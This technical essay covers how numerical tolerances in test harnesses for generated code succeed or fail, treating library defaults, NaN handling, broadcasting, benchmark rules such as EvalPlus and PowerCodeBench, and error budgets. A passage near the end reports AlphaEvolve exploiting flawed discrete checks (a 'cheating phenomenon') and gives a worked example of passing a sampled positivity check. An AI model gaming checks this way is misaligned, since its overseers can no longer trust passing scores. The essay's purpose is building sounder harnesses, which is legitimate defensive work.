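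Functions with nearly the same name can have different defaults. NumPy's `assert_allclose`, which raises an error when the comparison fails, defaults to an rtol of 1e-7 and an atol of 0. The `isclose` function in Astropy, an astronomy library, also has a default atol of 0, and a user reported it as broken because it did not treat 0 and 2.2e-16 as close.

| Function | Accepts when | Default rtol | Default atol |
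|---|---|---|---|
| `numpy.isclose`, `numpy.allclose`, `torch.allclose` | abs(a − b) ≤ atol + rtol × abs(b) | 1e-5 | 1e-8 |
| `numpy.testing.assert_allclose` | same | 1e-7 | 0 |
| `astropy.units.isclose` | same | 1e-5 | 0 |
| `pytest.approx` | abs(a − b) ≤ the larger of rtol × abs(b) and atol | 1e-6 | 1e-12 |
| `math.isclose` | abs(a − b) ≤ the larger of rtol × max(abs(a), abs(b)) and atol | 1e-9 | 0 |

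The default tolerances in PyTorch's testing function `assert_close` depend on the number format. For single precision, the relative tolerance (`rtol`) is 1.3e-6 and the absolute tolerance (`atol`) is 1e-5. For bfloat16, `rtol` increases to 1.6e-2.

Using < instead of ≤ in a comparison rule changes the result only when the difference between the two numbers exactly equals the tolerance. With zero tolerance, this happens whenever the numbers are equal. NumPy's `allclose` once used <, so with both tolerances at 0 it reported that 1.0 did not match 1.0. Kern explained in *atol in allclose* (2006) that nobody had meant the tolerances to be that small, since == already tests for exact equality.

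### Which number sets the scale

The sum rule calculates the relative tolerance from b only, so swapping the arguments can change the result. With rtol = 0.01 and atol = 0, an output of 100 passes against an expected value of 101.005, because the difference is 1.005 and the tolerance is 1.01005. An output of 101.005 fails against an expected value of 100, because the difference is the same but the tolerance is only 1.

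The expected value should be the second argument, so that the output of the program under test cannot affect the tolerance. If the arguments are reversed, a larger output increases the tolerance. The order hardly matters at rtol = 0.01. At rtol = 0.5, with an expected value of 10, the correct order accepts outputs from 5 to 15, while the reversed order accepts outputs from 6.7 to 20.

Python's `math.isclose` is symmetric. note.nkmk.me's *Check If the Floating Point Numbers Are Close in Python* gives its rule as

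|a − b| ≤ max(rel_tol × max(|a|, |b|), abs_tol).

Python's `math.isclose` scales the relative tolerance by the larger of the two numbers, so at a 1% tolerance, 100 and 101.005 match in either order. It permits a difference up to the larger of the relative and absolute tolerances instead of their sum, which can make the limit smaller for the same settings, though never by more than half. A symmetric test suits comparisons between two programs of equal standing, such as two independently written solvers, but is unnecessary when the harness has a trusted expected value.

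The defaults of `math.isclose` are strict. For `truncate_number(123.000001)`, they allow a difference of about 1e-15 from the expected 0.000001, but a correct implementation's result differs by 2.5e-15, so it fails. Because the default `abs_tol` is 0, only 0 itself counts as close to 0.

### Counting the numbers in between

A unit in the last place, or ulp, is the gap between one floating-point number and the next. A tester can count how many of these gaps separate the output from the expected value, instead of setting a tolerance. For example, the result of 0.1 + 0.2 is 1 ulp from 0.3. CuPy, a version of NumPy that runs on GPUs, has a check of this kind called `assert_array_max_ulp`.

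One ulp in double precision is between 1.1e-16 and 2.2e-16 times the number, so a limit of 4 ulps is roughly a relative tolerance of 4e-16 to 9e-16. This limit suits tests of a single operation or a library function such as the sine, where a good implementation is off by about one ulp. It is usually too strict for longer calculations. The two correct answers to the `truncate_number` example are about 12 million ulps apart, even though only one rounding separates them.

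Like a relative tolerance, the count stops being meaningful near zero, where floating-point numbers are so dense that more than 4 × 10¹⁸ doubles lie between 0 and 1e-16. The count also depends on the format. One ulp in single precision is as wide as about 500 million ulps in double precision, so both numbers must be in the same format before the harness counts.

### Integers

A relative tolerance makes no sense for a count or an identifier. With rtol = 1e-5, NumPy's rule permits a difference of about 1,235 from an expected 123456789, so it accepts 123456000. A harness that sends every output through `allclose` would mark this wrong integer as correct.

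Contest problems often have large integer answers, so it matters how their harnesses treat them. CCFlows' *testing_utils_codeforces.py*, a harness for problems from the contest site Codeforces, is based heavily on the one that the company Hugging Face distributes for APPS. It splits the printed output and the expected output into tokens at every space or line break. Each pair of tokens matches if

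- the two are the same text, or
- both are integers and the integers are equal, or
- both can be read as floating-point numbers that differ by less than 0.01.

The tolerance is absolute, so this harness correctly rejects 123456000 for 123456789. But unequal integers still go on to the third test. Doubles cannot represent every integer above 2⁵³, and 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992 on conversion, so the two match. Near 10¹⁸, doubles are 128 apart, so an answer wrong by 50 can pass. The harness could prevent this by rejecting unequal integer tokens before the third test.

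The absolute tolerance of 0.01 is also too loose for small real answers. If the expected value is a probability of 0.002, a program that prints 0 passes.

### NaN and infinity

Comparisons with NaN using `<=` or `>` are always false, so whether a NaN output passes depends on how the test is written. A harness that accepts an output only when `abs(a - b) <= tol` will reject NaN, but one that rejects an output only when `abs(a - b) > tol` will accept it. With the second harness, a program that returns NaN for every input would pass every test.

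A harness that first computes the largest error can lose a NaN in another way. Python's built-in `max` replaces its current value only with a larger one, and a NaN never counts as larger, so `max(0.1, nan)` is 0.1. NumPy's maximum returns NaN in this case.

Sometimes NaN is the right answer, for example where a measurement is missing. NumPy's `equal_nan` setting treats two NaNs in the same position as equal. It is off by default in `allclose` and on by default in `assert_allclose`. If the reference program fails on a test input and returns NaN, no program can pass that test with the setting off, not even a copy of the reference program. Turning it on lets a program pass if it also returns NaN there because of a failure. Benchmark makers can avoid both problems by checking that every expected value is finite unless they intended otherwise.

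NumPy treats infinities as equal if they have the same sign and position, but a handwritten version of the sum rule does not. If a and b are the same infinity, their difference is NaN and the test fails. If only b is infinite, both sides of the inequality are infinite and any finite output passes.

Reversing the arguments multiplies rtol by the output instead of the expected value, which can let an overflow pass the test. Suppose the expected value is 90,000 and the program computes 300 × 300 in half precision, which overflows to infinity. The difference is infinite, but so is rtol times the output, so the harness accepts infinity as an approximation of 90,000. The library functions check for infinities separately and reject this result.

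### Shape, type and structure

Before NumPy compares two arrays of different shapes, it stretches them to a common shape if it can, a step called broadcasting. If a program should return the voltages at a thousand points in a network but returns the single number 1.0, `allclose` compares 1.0 with each expected voltage. The program passes if every expected voltage differs from 1.0 by no more than the tolerance. An empty array also matches any expected array with one element, because broadcasting leaves no elements to compare.

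Broadcasting also causes false rejections. A list of a thousand numbers and a column of a thousand numbers have different shapes in NumPy, so `allclose` compares every number in one with every number in the other, a million pairs in all. A column of correct values then fails unless the values are nearly all the same. `assert_allclose` raises an error if the shapes differ, but it still compares a single number with every element of an array unless the tester sets `strict=True`. Whether a column should count as correct depends on the task, but either way the harness should check the shape before it compares any values.

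A harness that reads printed text has even less structure to compare. CCFlows turns line breaks into spaces, so a 2×3 matrix matches a 3×2 matrix if the numbers come in the same order. It also has an option for truncated test data marked with an ellipsis. With this option on, the harness drops the last line of the program's output and passes the program if nothing is left, so any program that prints one line passes such a test, whatever that line contains.

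Type mismatches cause milder problems. In Python, 1 == 1.0 and True == 1 are both true, but a tuple never equals a list, even with the same elements. A harness that relies on == therefore accepts True when the expected value is 1 and rejects a tuple when the expected value is a list.

Many functions return several results at once, such as a dictionary of arrays, and a harness has to compare them piece by piece. FEM-Bench does this with a recursive function that goes through lists, tuples and dictionaries, applies the tolerance to each number or array, and stops at the first mismatch. EvoEval, a set of 828 problems that GPT-4 derived from HumanEval, works similarly. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) explains that EvoEval's harness checks types as it goes and compares the length of two dictionaries before their keys and values.

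Such a procedure can still fail when dictionary keys are computed numbers. If the harness looks up each expected key in the program's dictionary, Python searches for an exact match. Looking up 0.3 therefore doesn't find a value stored under 0.30000000000000004.

### Element by element or as a whole

`allclose` applies the tolerance to each element of an array separately and accepts the array only if all of them pass. The alternative is to compare the overall size of the error with the overall size of the expected array:

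‖a − b‖ ≤ rtol × ‖b‖.

The double bars denote a norm, usually the square root of the sum of squares.

If the expected array is 1000, 1 and 0.001 and the output is 1000, 1 and 0, the relative error in the norm is only 1e-6. A tolerance of 1e-5 therefore accepts the output, although the last element has a relative error of 100 percent. The element-by-element test with NumPy's defaults rejects it. The norm can also hide a large error in a single element when the array is large. If the expected array holds a million ones and a program returns 0 for one of them, the expected norm is 1,000 and the error is 1, a relative error of 0.1 percent.

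But the norm test handles elements that should be zero much better. If the expected array is 1000 and 0, and a correct program returns 1000 and 1e-13, a purely relative test of each element fails this output. The norm test passes it because the error is tiny compared with 1000. A compromise is to test each element with atol set to a small fraction of the largest expected value. This catches the wrong element in the array of a million ones and still accepts the 1e-13, although it can miss the lost 0.001 in the first example.

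Neither scale makes sense if the elements have different units. The displacement vector in FEM-Bench's beam task contains both lengths and angles, so changing from metres to millimetres would multiply the lengths by a thousand and leave the angles unchanged, giving the lengths more weight in the norm. A harness can compare the lengths and angles separately, each with its own tolerance.

### The rules that benchmarks use

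The published rules give different results for the same small answer. The last column of this table shows whether each rule accepts a program that returns 0 for `truncate_number(123.000001)`.

| Benchmark | Year | Source | Rule for real numbers | Accepts 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixEval | 2022 | Haque and colleagues | difference below 1e-8 | no |
| EvalPlus | 2023 | Liu and colleagues | difference at most 1e-6 + 1e-7 × abs(b), unless the task sets its own tolerance | yes |
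| EvoEval | 2024 | Xia and colleagues | difference within 1e-6 | yes |
| FEM-Bench | 2025 | Mohammadzadeh and colleagues | configurable tolerance, applied recursively | depends on the setting |

EvalPlus is the framework with which Liu and colleagues extended HumanEval's tests. Its rule has more parts than its usual description, an absolute tolerance of 1e-6, suggests. Usami and colleagues audited one version of it in October 2026 and give the formula for a real-valued output as

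|a − b| ≤ t + 1e-7 × |b|.

Here t is a tolerance that each task declares. Many tasks declare 0, in which case the harness uses 1e-6 if the expected value is a floating-point number. The relative part determines the permitted difference when |b| exceeds 10. For an expected value of one million, the permitted difference is about 0.1.

The harness first tests for exact equality. If that fails, it accepts a number within the tolerance, but only if the two values have the same type. The integer 3 therefore passes when the expected value is 3.0, because the two are equal in Python. It fails when the expected value is 3.0000001, although the floating-point number 3.0 would pass.

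The tolerance can also change during a run. The harness keeps t in a variable, and once a floating-point expected value raises it from 0 to 1e-6, it stays there for the task's remaining inputs, so the harness also compares later integers with a tolerance. HumanEval's median task can return either type, because the median of an odd number of integers is one of them, while the median of an even number is an average. Suppose the expected median is the integer 20,000,000 and a program returns 20,000,001. If this input comes first, the harness requires equality and rejects the program. If an input with a floating-point median came earlier, the harness allows a difference of 2 and accepts the program. Such cases must be rare, because they need mixed types and integers of at least about ten million, but a verdict should not depend on the order of the inputs. Recomputing t for each input would fix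 this.

An input's type can also determine whether a program passes. In one HumanEval task, a function adds up the squares of the odd integers in a list. One generated program treated 1.0 and 3.0 as integers, but the reference program ignores them because of their type. The generated program passed its own tests but failed EvalPlus's. In the first of the audit's two groups of tasks, one model had four programs with this pair of results, all for this task. Usami and colleagues leave open whether a human reader would call 1.0 an integer, and changing the tolerance would not settle it.

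Benchmarks handle tasks with several correct outputs in different ways. FixEval leaves out many of these tasks. FEM-Bench has a setting that accepts an output with its sign reversed, which suits eigenvectors, and EvoEval has custom checks for individual problems.

EvalPlus has a special check for `find_zero`, which must return a point where a polynomial equals zero. The harness evaluates the polynomial at the returned point and accepts the point if the result is within 1e-4 of zero. This allows any correct root, but the tolerance is absolute, so multiplying a polynomial by a million makes the test a million times stricter without changing the roots. For 10⁶x − 1, a root that is off by 1e-9 gives 0.001 and fails.

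Usami and colleagues ran EvalPlus's own reference program for this task on the task's 788 added inputs, and it failed on seven. In one case it returned about 0.0491, where the polynomial's value was about −143. A recalculation with 100 digits confirmed that all seven roots violated the tolerance but did not show why. The reference programs for the other 163 tasks passed all their tests.

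## How wide a tolerance should be in engineering tasks

The tolerance in an engineering task has to be wider than the difference between correct programs and narrower than the error a serious bug causes. A tester can measure both. Two correct programs may agree to eight digits, while a serious bug may change the result by only half a percent. Benchmark makers often allow an error of about 1 percent, on the grounds that few engineers need more precision, but the precision an engineer needs is a poor guide to the tolerance because a 1 percent tolerance would miss that bug.

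### An error budget

Suppose an engineer wants to know the lowest voltage in a power network after a line fails. A power-flow program takes the loads, generators and lines and calculates the voltage at each bus, a point where these connect. Engineers usually state voltages per unit, as a fraction of the nominal value, so a voltage of 0.9861 is 1.39 percent below nominal.

An engineer can accept an error that is too small to change a decision. If the voltage has to stay above 0.95, an error of 0.01 makes no difference when the computed voltage is 0.9861, but it could hide a violation when the computed voltage is 0.955.

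The loads are estimates, which adds further uncertainty. If every load is 5 percent higher than assumed, the voltage drop grows by roughly 5 percent, from 0.0139 to 0.0146, and the true voltage is about 0.0007 lower than the computed value.

Truncation error comes from the method, such as using a coarse mesh or stopping an iteration before it reaches the exact solution. Power-flow programs need no mesh, but they iterate until the power entering and leaving each bus balances to within a set limit. The remaining error can be very small. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026) reports that the worst imbalance a GPU solver left after five iterations was 2.31e-10, against a limit of 1e-8, in a test of 9,000 scenarios on each of 15 networks. In double precision, rounding error is usually even smaller than truncation error, unless the problem or the algorithm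 magnifies it.

Only truncation and rounding error should widen the tolerance. The harness gives the same loads to the reference program and the generated one, so a mistake in the loads shifts both outputs together and largely cancels in the comparison. The accuracy required for the decision shouldn't widen the tolerance either, because a bug that shifts the voltage by 0.005 in one network may shift it by 0.05 in another. The tester can use the required accuracy to decide which bugs matter, but still has to find inputs that expose them.

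For power flow, the tolerance can be very small. Power Grid Model's *Model validation* describes checking that library against pandapower, a separate Python library for power networks, with a tolerance of 1e-5. The developers first had to work around a difference in how the two libraries model the impedance of a power source. Such differences in convention can change results by much more than rounding error does, so a task should state which convention it expects.

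Published tolerances often mix these quantities. *Integrating Slides, Mathematics, and Simulation in One Page* (2026), which checks simulations that a language model wrote for engineering courses, bases its 1 percent tolerance on what students can see, since 1 percent is about three pixels on a 300-pixel axis. It allows 2 percent for one method of simulating electromagnetic waves. The extra allowance is for truncation error, because the method's grid makes waves travel at slightly the wrong speed.

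*Effect of Abstractions and Prompting Strategies on LLM-Guided High-Performance Optimizations* (2026) compares the output of optimised programs with that of the original C code using atol = 1e-2 and rtol = 2e-7, and gives precision errors as the reason for these tolerances. The relative tolerance is close to single-precision rounding error, but it exceeds the absolute tolerance only for values above 50,000. When the expected value is 1, an output can be off by 1 percent and still pass, which is far more than rounding normally causes.

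### Between correct variation and the smallest fault

Let x be the exact answer to the problem as the task states it. The expected value b differs from x by at most some error e₁, and the output a of a correct program differs from x by at most e₂. The two can therefore differ from each other by up to

V = e₁ + e₂.

This is the legitimate variation, and the tolerance t must be at least V if every correct program is to pass. Now suppose a fault shifts the output of such a program by D. The shift may happen to point towards the expected value, so the faulty output can be as close to b as D − V. To reject it in every case, t must be smaller than that:

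V ≤ t < D − V.

A suitable tolerance exists only if D is more than twice V.

In Dovelos's electrode problem, the expected impedance of 93.95 ohms is practically exact, and the correct program returned 93.90, so V is 0.05 ohms for this program. Insulating the top boundary by mistake raised the output by 0.26 ohms, so D is 0.26 and D − V is 0.21. A tolerance of 0.1 percent, or 0.094 ohms, lies between V and D − V and therefore gives the right verdict on both programs. However, a correct program with a coarser mesh might be off by more than that, so the task description would have to specify the required accuracy.

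*Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of the field, reports an experiment by Kelly and colleagues in which tests with a smaller tolerance detected more faults. The same reasoning explains this result. Lowering t brings more faults above the limit, and it has no drawback until t reaches V.

### Measuring the gap

V and D are hard to calculate for a large program, but a tester can estimate them by experiment:

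1. Run several correct programs that differ in ways the task allows, such as method, order of operations or hardware. Record the largest difference from the expected value.
2. Run programs with known faults, including one that leaves out a step the task asks for. Record the smallest difference.
3. Place the tolerance between the two. If the correct programs differ by up to 1e-5 and the wrong ones by at least 1e-2, then 3e-4 leaves a factor of about 30 on each side.
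4. Repeat the comparison with other programs and inputs.

The last step matters because a tolerance chosen after seeing every test result seems to work better than it does. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) therefore also tests tolerances for checking GPU code that were set beforehand on separate inputs, as a developer would have to do.

In *GPUPhysBench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) did such a calibration for a benchmark of 50 physics simulations. Each task prescribes the numerical method, the boundary conditions and, where needed, when iteration should stop, to limit how much correct programs can differ. Most tasks compare the output with that of a reference program. Dividing the error by the task's tolerance puts all tasks on one scale, where a score below 1 passes.

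| Programs | Number | Error divided by tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Reference programs rebuilt with different rounding | 45 | median 0.012, largest 0.18 |
| Generated programs that passed | 234 | median 0.027, largest 0.60 |
| Generated programs that failed | 27 | smallest 2.2 |
| Reference programs with a planted fault | 36 | median about 1,600, smallest 1.7 |

For the first row, Sun and colleagues switched off fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes xy + z with one rounding instead of two. This changes nearly every rounding in the program but not the algorithm, so it underestimates how much correct programs can differ. The programs that language models wrote independently came much closer to the limit.

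The planted faults were single edits that a programmer could plausibly make, such as a missing term or a reversed sign. All 36 failed, but a few failed only narrowly. One reversed gravity in a fluid simulation and scored just 1.7. Each test runs a single short time step, in which gravity changes the velocities much less than the pressure does. A longer run would give the fault more time to affect the result, but small differences between correct programs could also grow.

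Two of the correct programs closest to the limit, at 0.56 and 0.60, simulated one step of a fluid's motion. Sun and colleagues traced the error to the reference program, which stops its pressure calculation at a relative residual of 1e-4, as the task prescribes. The residual is the amount by which a solution fails to satisfy its equations. When they recomputed the expected values with a residual of 1e-6, the scores fell to 0.18 and 0.29. When one of the generated programs also solved its equations to 1e-6, its score fell to 0.001. Rounding caused almost none of the difference, and a more accurate reference program would widen the gap between these scores and the limit without changing the tolerance.

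In the main evaluation, no score fell between 0.60 and 2.2, so any threshold in that range would have given the same verdicts. When two of the models repeated the tasks, one program for collisions in cloth scored within that range, with 0.88 on the public inputs and 1.38 on the hidden ones.

If a correct program's output can be as far from the expected value as a wrong program's, no tolerance can separate the two, and the tester has to change the test. The tester can compute the expected value more accurately, prescribe more of the method, choose an input on which the fault has a larger effect, or compare a quantity more sensitive to the fault.

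### One percent of a voltage

Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) introduced PowerCodeBench, a set of 2,000 tasks on 39 power networks, in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*. For each task, the model receives a request in ordinary language and writes a pandapower program that prints one value. In 1,848 tasks the expected value is a real number, and the harness compares the output with it using atol = 1e-3 and rtol = 1e-2. In the other 152 the expected value is an integer or a true-or-false answer, and the output must match it exactly.

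One task asks the model to put two units in parallel at a transformer, disconnect a line in a 200-bus network, run a power flow and report the lowest voltage. The expected value is 0.9861. Wu and colleagues describe their rule as a mixed absolute and relative tolerance without giving the formula. If the harness adds the two parts, as NumPy does, the permitted difference is

0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9861 = 0.01086,

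and the harness accepts outputs from about 0.9752 to 0.9970. If it uses the larger part, as `math.isclose` does, the range is about 0.9762 to 0.9960. The choice makes little difference here, because the relative part is about ten times the absolute one.

Either range is wide for a voltage. Operators often aim to keep voltages between 0.95 and 1.05, and the first range covers more than a fifth of that band. The useful information in the result is mostly its distance from 1, which is 0.0139, and the tolerance is 78 percent of that. A program could report a voltage drop of 0.003 or 0.0248 and still pass. The same settings are much stricter for quantities that vary more. In another task, a line's expected loading is 137.875 percent of its capacity, and the harness allows an error of about 1.4 percentage points.

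A program can therefore pass without making the change the task requests. Suppose the lowest voltage in the unmodified network were 0.9800. A program that ignored both the transformer and the line would print 0.9800 and pass, since this is only 0.0061 below the expected value. A tolerance of 0.001 would reject it. But disconnecting a line may leave the lowest voltage almost unchanged, for instance if it occurs in a distant part of the network. A program that omitted the disconnection could then pass even with a very narrow tolerance.

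Running each reference program again without the requested change could identify such tasks. If the output still passes, the task needs a different change or a different quantity to report. Wu and colleagues applied a similar condition to two smaller benchmarks of 90 tasks each, which use other power-system libraries. They admitted a task only if its answer was sensitive to the requested change.

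### Programs that match for the wrong reason

Wu and colleagues also audited whether programs whose output matched the expected number had performed the requested analysis. They compared two ways of helping a model. In plain repair, the model receives the error message when its program crashes and can try again up to three times. The full workflow also selects documentation for the model before the program is written, guides the repairs, and indicates when the number is wrong without revealing the right one.

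A fair comparison needs the same model and task for both workflows. Wu and colleagues found 2,106 combinations of model and task in which both workflows had produced a matching number, and sampled 170 of them. They reran the programs and recorded which network each one loaded, what it changed, which solver it called and where the printed number came from. Two practising power engineers independently reviewed the outputs that automatic checks had flagged. The unflagged outputs got a separate review.

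The full workflow performed the requested analysis in 88 percent of the pairs, compared with 66 percent for plain repair, a difference of 21.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 14.7 to 28.8).

| | Plain repair: right analysis | Plain repair: wrong analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Full workflow: right analysis** | 108 | 41 |
| **Full workflow: wrong analysis** | 4 | 17 |

All 340 programs in this table had passed the numerical check, so a score based on that check would have shown no difference between the two workflows.

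The reviewers ignored differences in programming style and accepted equivalent calculations. They counted an omitted change as an error even when it did not affect the number, because the program had not done what the engineer asked and might fail on the next network. Another type of error was using the wrong solver. Some tasks ask for a DC power flow, a simplified linear calculation. One program requested it with `runpp(method='dc')`, but pandapower silently ignores that setting and runs the full AC calculation. The two results can agree within 1 percent.

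In a broader sample of the full workflow with open-weight models, an estimated 18.5 percent of the passing programs had done the wrong analysis. The share was about 45 percent for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and 15 percent for the largest models. Llama-405B, one of the largest models, had the study's highest reported accuracy, 68.7 percent. If the 15 percent rate applies to it, it performed the requested analysis and matched the number on about 59 percent of the tasks. Wu and colleagues call the 18.5 percent a false-acceptance rate, but it differs from the rate a in the earlier error formula because it is a share of the passing programs rather than of the wrong ones.

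Wu and colleagues also tested the tolerance directly by comparing the audit's recorded numbers again with both tolerances ten times smaller. For the voltage task, this would give a range from about 0.9850 to 0.9872. In the broader sample, the smaller tolerances rejected 34 of the 84 wrong programs and only 5 of the 291 right ones, so the original tolerance was clearly too wide. But the other 50 wrong programs still matched, so most of the problem lies in what the tasks measure.

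There was little sign of the opposite error, rejecting correct programs because the tolerance was too narrow. Among 100 programs that ran but failed the original check, 89 were wrong and 3 had ambiguous tasks. The remaining 8 did the right analysis but presented the result in a form the harness did not match. A wider tolerance would not generally fix such mismatches.

Checks on a program's behaviour can catch errors that a check of its numerical output misses. The automatic checks compared the modified network, the solver calls and the extraction of the result with those of the reference program, and tested whether the output responded when the network changed. They flagged 129 of the 143 wrong programs in the full audit sample, but also 170 correct ones. They are therefore useful for choosing which programs an engineer should review, but too unreliable to decide whether a program is correct.

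### Offsets, scales and angles

The voltage task is difficult to test because a relative tolerance is proportional to a value's distance from zero, while what matters about a voltage is its distance from 1. Temperatures have the same problem. A tolerance of one percent allows an error of 3 degrees at 300 kelvin, but only about 0.27 degrees if the same temperature is given in Celsius, as 26.85.

A harness can avoid this by subtracting a known starting value. GPUPhysBench compares how far each particle moves during a time step instead of comparing its position. If a particle starts at 100 and should move by 0.001, a program that never moves it has a relative error of only 1e-5 in the position, but 100 percent in the displacement. Subtraction also makes rounding errors larger relative to the value being compared. Single-precision numbers near 100 are 7.6e-6 apart, so storing the new position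 can by itself cause an error of 0.4 percent in the displacement, and the tolerance has to allow for it.

Decibels need a different conversion because they are logarithmic. At −60 decibels, a relative tolerance of 1 percent allows a difference of 0.6 decibels, which is about 7 percent of the signal's amplitude. At 0 decibels, an ordinary signal level, it allows no difference. *Integrating Slides, Mathematics, and Simulation in One Page* therefore converts decibels back to amplitudes before applying its tolerance.

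Signals that vary over time often pass through zero, so testers divide the error by the range of the expected signal, its maximum minus its minimum. How they average the error over time then affects how long a large error can last without failing the test. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) accepts a component of a simulated pipe system if the mean absolute error is at most 5 percent of the range. If a pressure surge lasts for 3 percent of the simulation and sets the range, a program that misses the surge but is otherwise correct still passes. The course simulations use the root-mean-square error instead, which gives large errors more weight. With their 1 percent limit, an error as large as the range can last for only 0.01 percent of the signal. A harness that must catch brief surges should also check the largest error.

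Angles repeat after a full turn, so 359.9 and −0.1 degrees are the same direction. A harness should compute the difference as

d = ((a − b + 180) mod 360) − 180

and apply an absolute tolerance to d. In a power network, the zero of the voltage angle is also arbitrary. Engineers assign it to one bus, and only the differences between buses affect the power flows. Two correct programs with different reference buses would report different angles everywhere, so the harness should first subtract the angle at the same bus from both outputs.

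Even then, a relative tolerance can miss large errors. Suppose two neighbouring buses have angles of −30.0 and −30.5 degrees. A 1% tolerance allows each angle to be off by about 0.3 degrees, so their difference of 0.5 degrees could come out anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.1. The power on a line between them is roughly proportional to that difference, so it could more than double or even reverse direction while both angles pass. If the task is about power flows, it is better to compare the flows.

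### Slack in constraints

Some tasks require the cheapest schedule or the best design within a set of limits. The harness checks the limits and scores the result. If it allows small violations to accommodate rounding, an optimiser can use that allowance to improve its score.

Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts. A line with a limit of 100 megawatts delivers power at $30 per megawatt-hour, and a local plant supplies the rest at $50. The cheapest schedule within the limit takes 100 megawatts from the line and 50 from the plant, for $5,500 an hour. If the harness accepts flows up to 1 percent over the limit, a program can take 101 megawatts from the line and 49 from the plant, for $5,480 an hour. This schedule is cheaper than the correct one only because it breaks the limit. It saves $20 an hour by moving one megawatt from the plant to the line, and in a large network such savings add up over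 many lines.

For most engineering limits, the slack should cover only rounding, for example 1e-8 of the limit. The program in this example could then save only $0.00002 an hour. Using the whole allowance is sometimes harmless, when the limit is part of the task. For example, GPUPhysBench checks some of its tasks by their residual and rewards speed, so programs stop iterating soon after they meet the limit. The median passing program for these tasks used 73 percent of the permitted residual.

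A more serious leak appears when a condition must hold everywhere but the harness checks it only at selected points. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps versions that score well. They observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the checks instead of solving the problem. One example is a check that replaces a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a discrete version.

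A small example shows how this can happen. A program may choose the number c in

f(x) = 1 − c sin²(10πx),

and must make the average of f between 0 and 1 as small as possible without letting f become negative. The average is 1 − c/2, and the condition requires c ≤ 1, so the best possible score is 0.5. Now suppose the harness tests f only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The sine is zero at all of these points, so f equals 1 there for every c. With c = 100, the program passes with an average of −49, which no function without negative values can have. Adding more points blocks this particular trick, but a search that can also change the frequency of the sine can look for a new gap.

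Interval arithmetic can check all points at once. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up at every step, so the true value stays between them. For every x from 0 to 0.1, sin²(10πx) lies between 0 and 1. With c = 0.9, f lies between 0.1 and 1, which proves that it is positive on the whole interval. With c = 100, the bounds are −99 and 1, which don't show whether f is positive everywhere, so the harness splits the interval. Between 0.04 and 0.06, both bounds are below −89, so the condition fails.

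Exact arithmetic is another remedy. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for an upper bound on the exponent that governs how fast large matrices can be multiplied. Later results have overtaken the bound, but the method used to check it applies more widely. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote the search program, and each version ran in floating-point arithmetic for about five hours on one GPU. A separate program then rounded the solution to fractions while keeping it valid, and evaluated it exactly. Logarithms generally have no exact fractional value, so the program replaced each with a fraction that was slightly too large or too small, whichever made the condition being checked harder to meet. The final bound contained no rounding errors, so the search could not use them to get a better result.

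Both remedies need some room inside the constraints. A floating-point solution that lies exactly on a limit often violates it in the last digit, so the program has to move it slightly inwards before an exact check. Interval arithmetic can also give bounds that are much too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, it gives x − x a range of −1 to 1, because it treats the two x's as unrelated.

*Effective alpha theory certification using interval arithmetic* (2024) uses interval arithmetic to prove that an approximate solution of a set of equations lies near an exact one. In a test with six variables, shrinking the interval improved the bounds at first, but very small intervals helped little more. If a harness cannot determine whether a solution meets a condition, it should split the interval further or rewrite the formula before counting the result as a failure.

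## Ill-conditioned problems

Some problems magnify small input changes so much that even a correct program's answer can fall outside the tolerance. In HumanEval's `truncate_number` task, for example, subtracting 123 from 123.000001 turns the negligible error in storing 123.000001 into a relative error of 2.5e-9.

The condition number measures this magnification. It is the largest factor by which a problem can multiply a small relative change in its input, whatever algorithm solves it. For a function f of one number x, it is

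κ = |x × f′(x) / f(x)|.

Here f(x) = x − 123 and f′(x) = 1, so the condition number κ is 123 / 0.000001, or about 120 million. A problem with a large condition number is ill-conditioned.

The condition number of a sum is the sum of its terms' absolute values divided by the absolute value of the result. For 1e16 + 1 − 1e16, it is about 2e16. Multiplying this by the unit roundoff of 1.1e-16 gives about 2, so rounding can destroy every digit of the answer. As shown earlier, one order of operations returns 0 instead of 1. The other order returns exactly 1, which is possible because the condition number describes the worst case.

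### Two supports 0.1 millimetres apart

Suppose two supports hold up a beam, at 1 and 1.0001 metres from its end. Together they carry a load of 2 kilonewtons, placed midway between them. The forces on the supports, x₁ and x₂, must add up to the load, and their turning effects about the end of the beam must balance the load's:

x₁ + x₂ = 2
x₁ + 1.0001 x₂ = 2.0001.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.0001 x₂ = 0.0001, so each support carries 1 kilonewton. In matrix form the system is Ax = b, with A = [[1, 1], [1, 1.0001]], b = [2, 2.0001] and x = [1, 1].

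Changing the last entry of b from 2.0001 to 2.0002 corresponds to moving the load by 0.05 millimetres. The load then sits directly over the second support, and the solution becomes [0, 2]. A relative change of 5e-5 in b changes the solution by 100 percent, a relative change 20,000 times as large.

The condition number of a linear system is

κ = ‖A‖ × ‖A⁻¹‖.

In this section, the norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry, and the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. The inverse of A is [[10001, −10000], [−10000, 10000]], so κ is 2.0001 × 20001, or about 40,000. This is twice the magnification in the example because changing both entries of b by 0.0001 in opposite directions would move the solution about twice as far.

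### Forward and backward error

Let x̂ be the solution a program computes and x the true solution. The forward error of x̂ is its relative distance from x, ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖. Its backward error is the smallest relative change to the input that would make x̂ exactly right. For the supports, [0, 2] has a forward error of 1, but its backward error is tiny because it is the exact answer when the load is moved by 0.05 millimetres.

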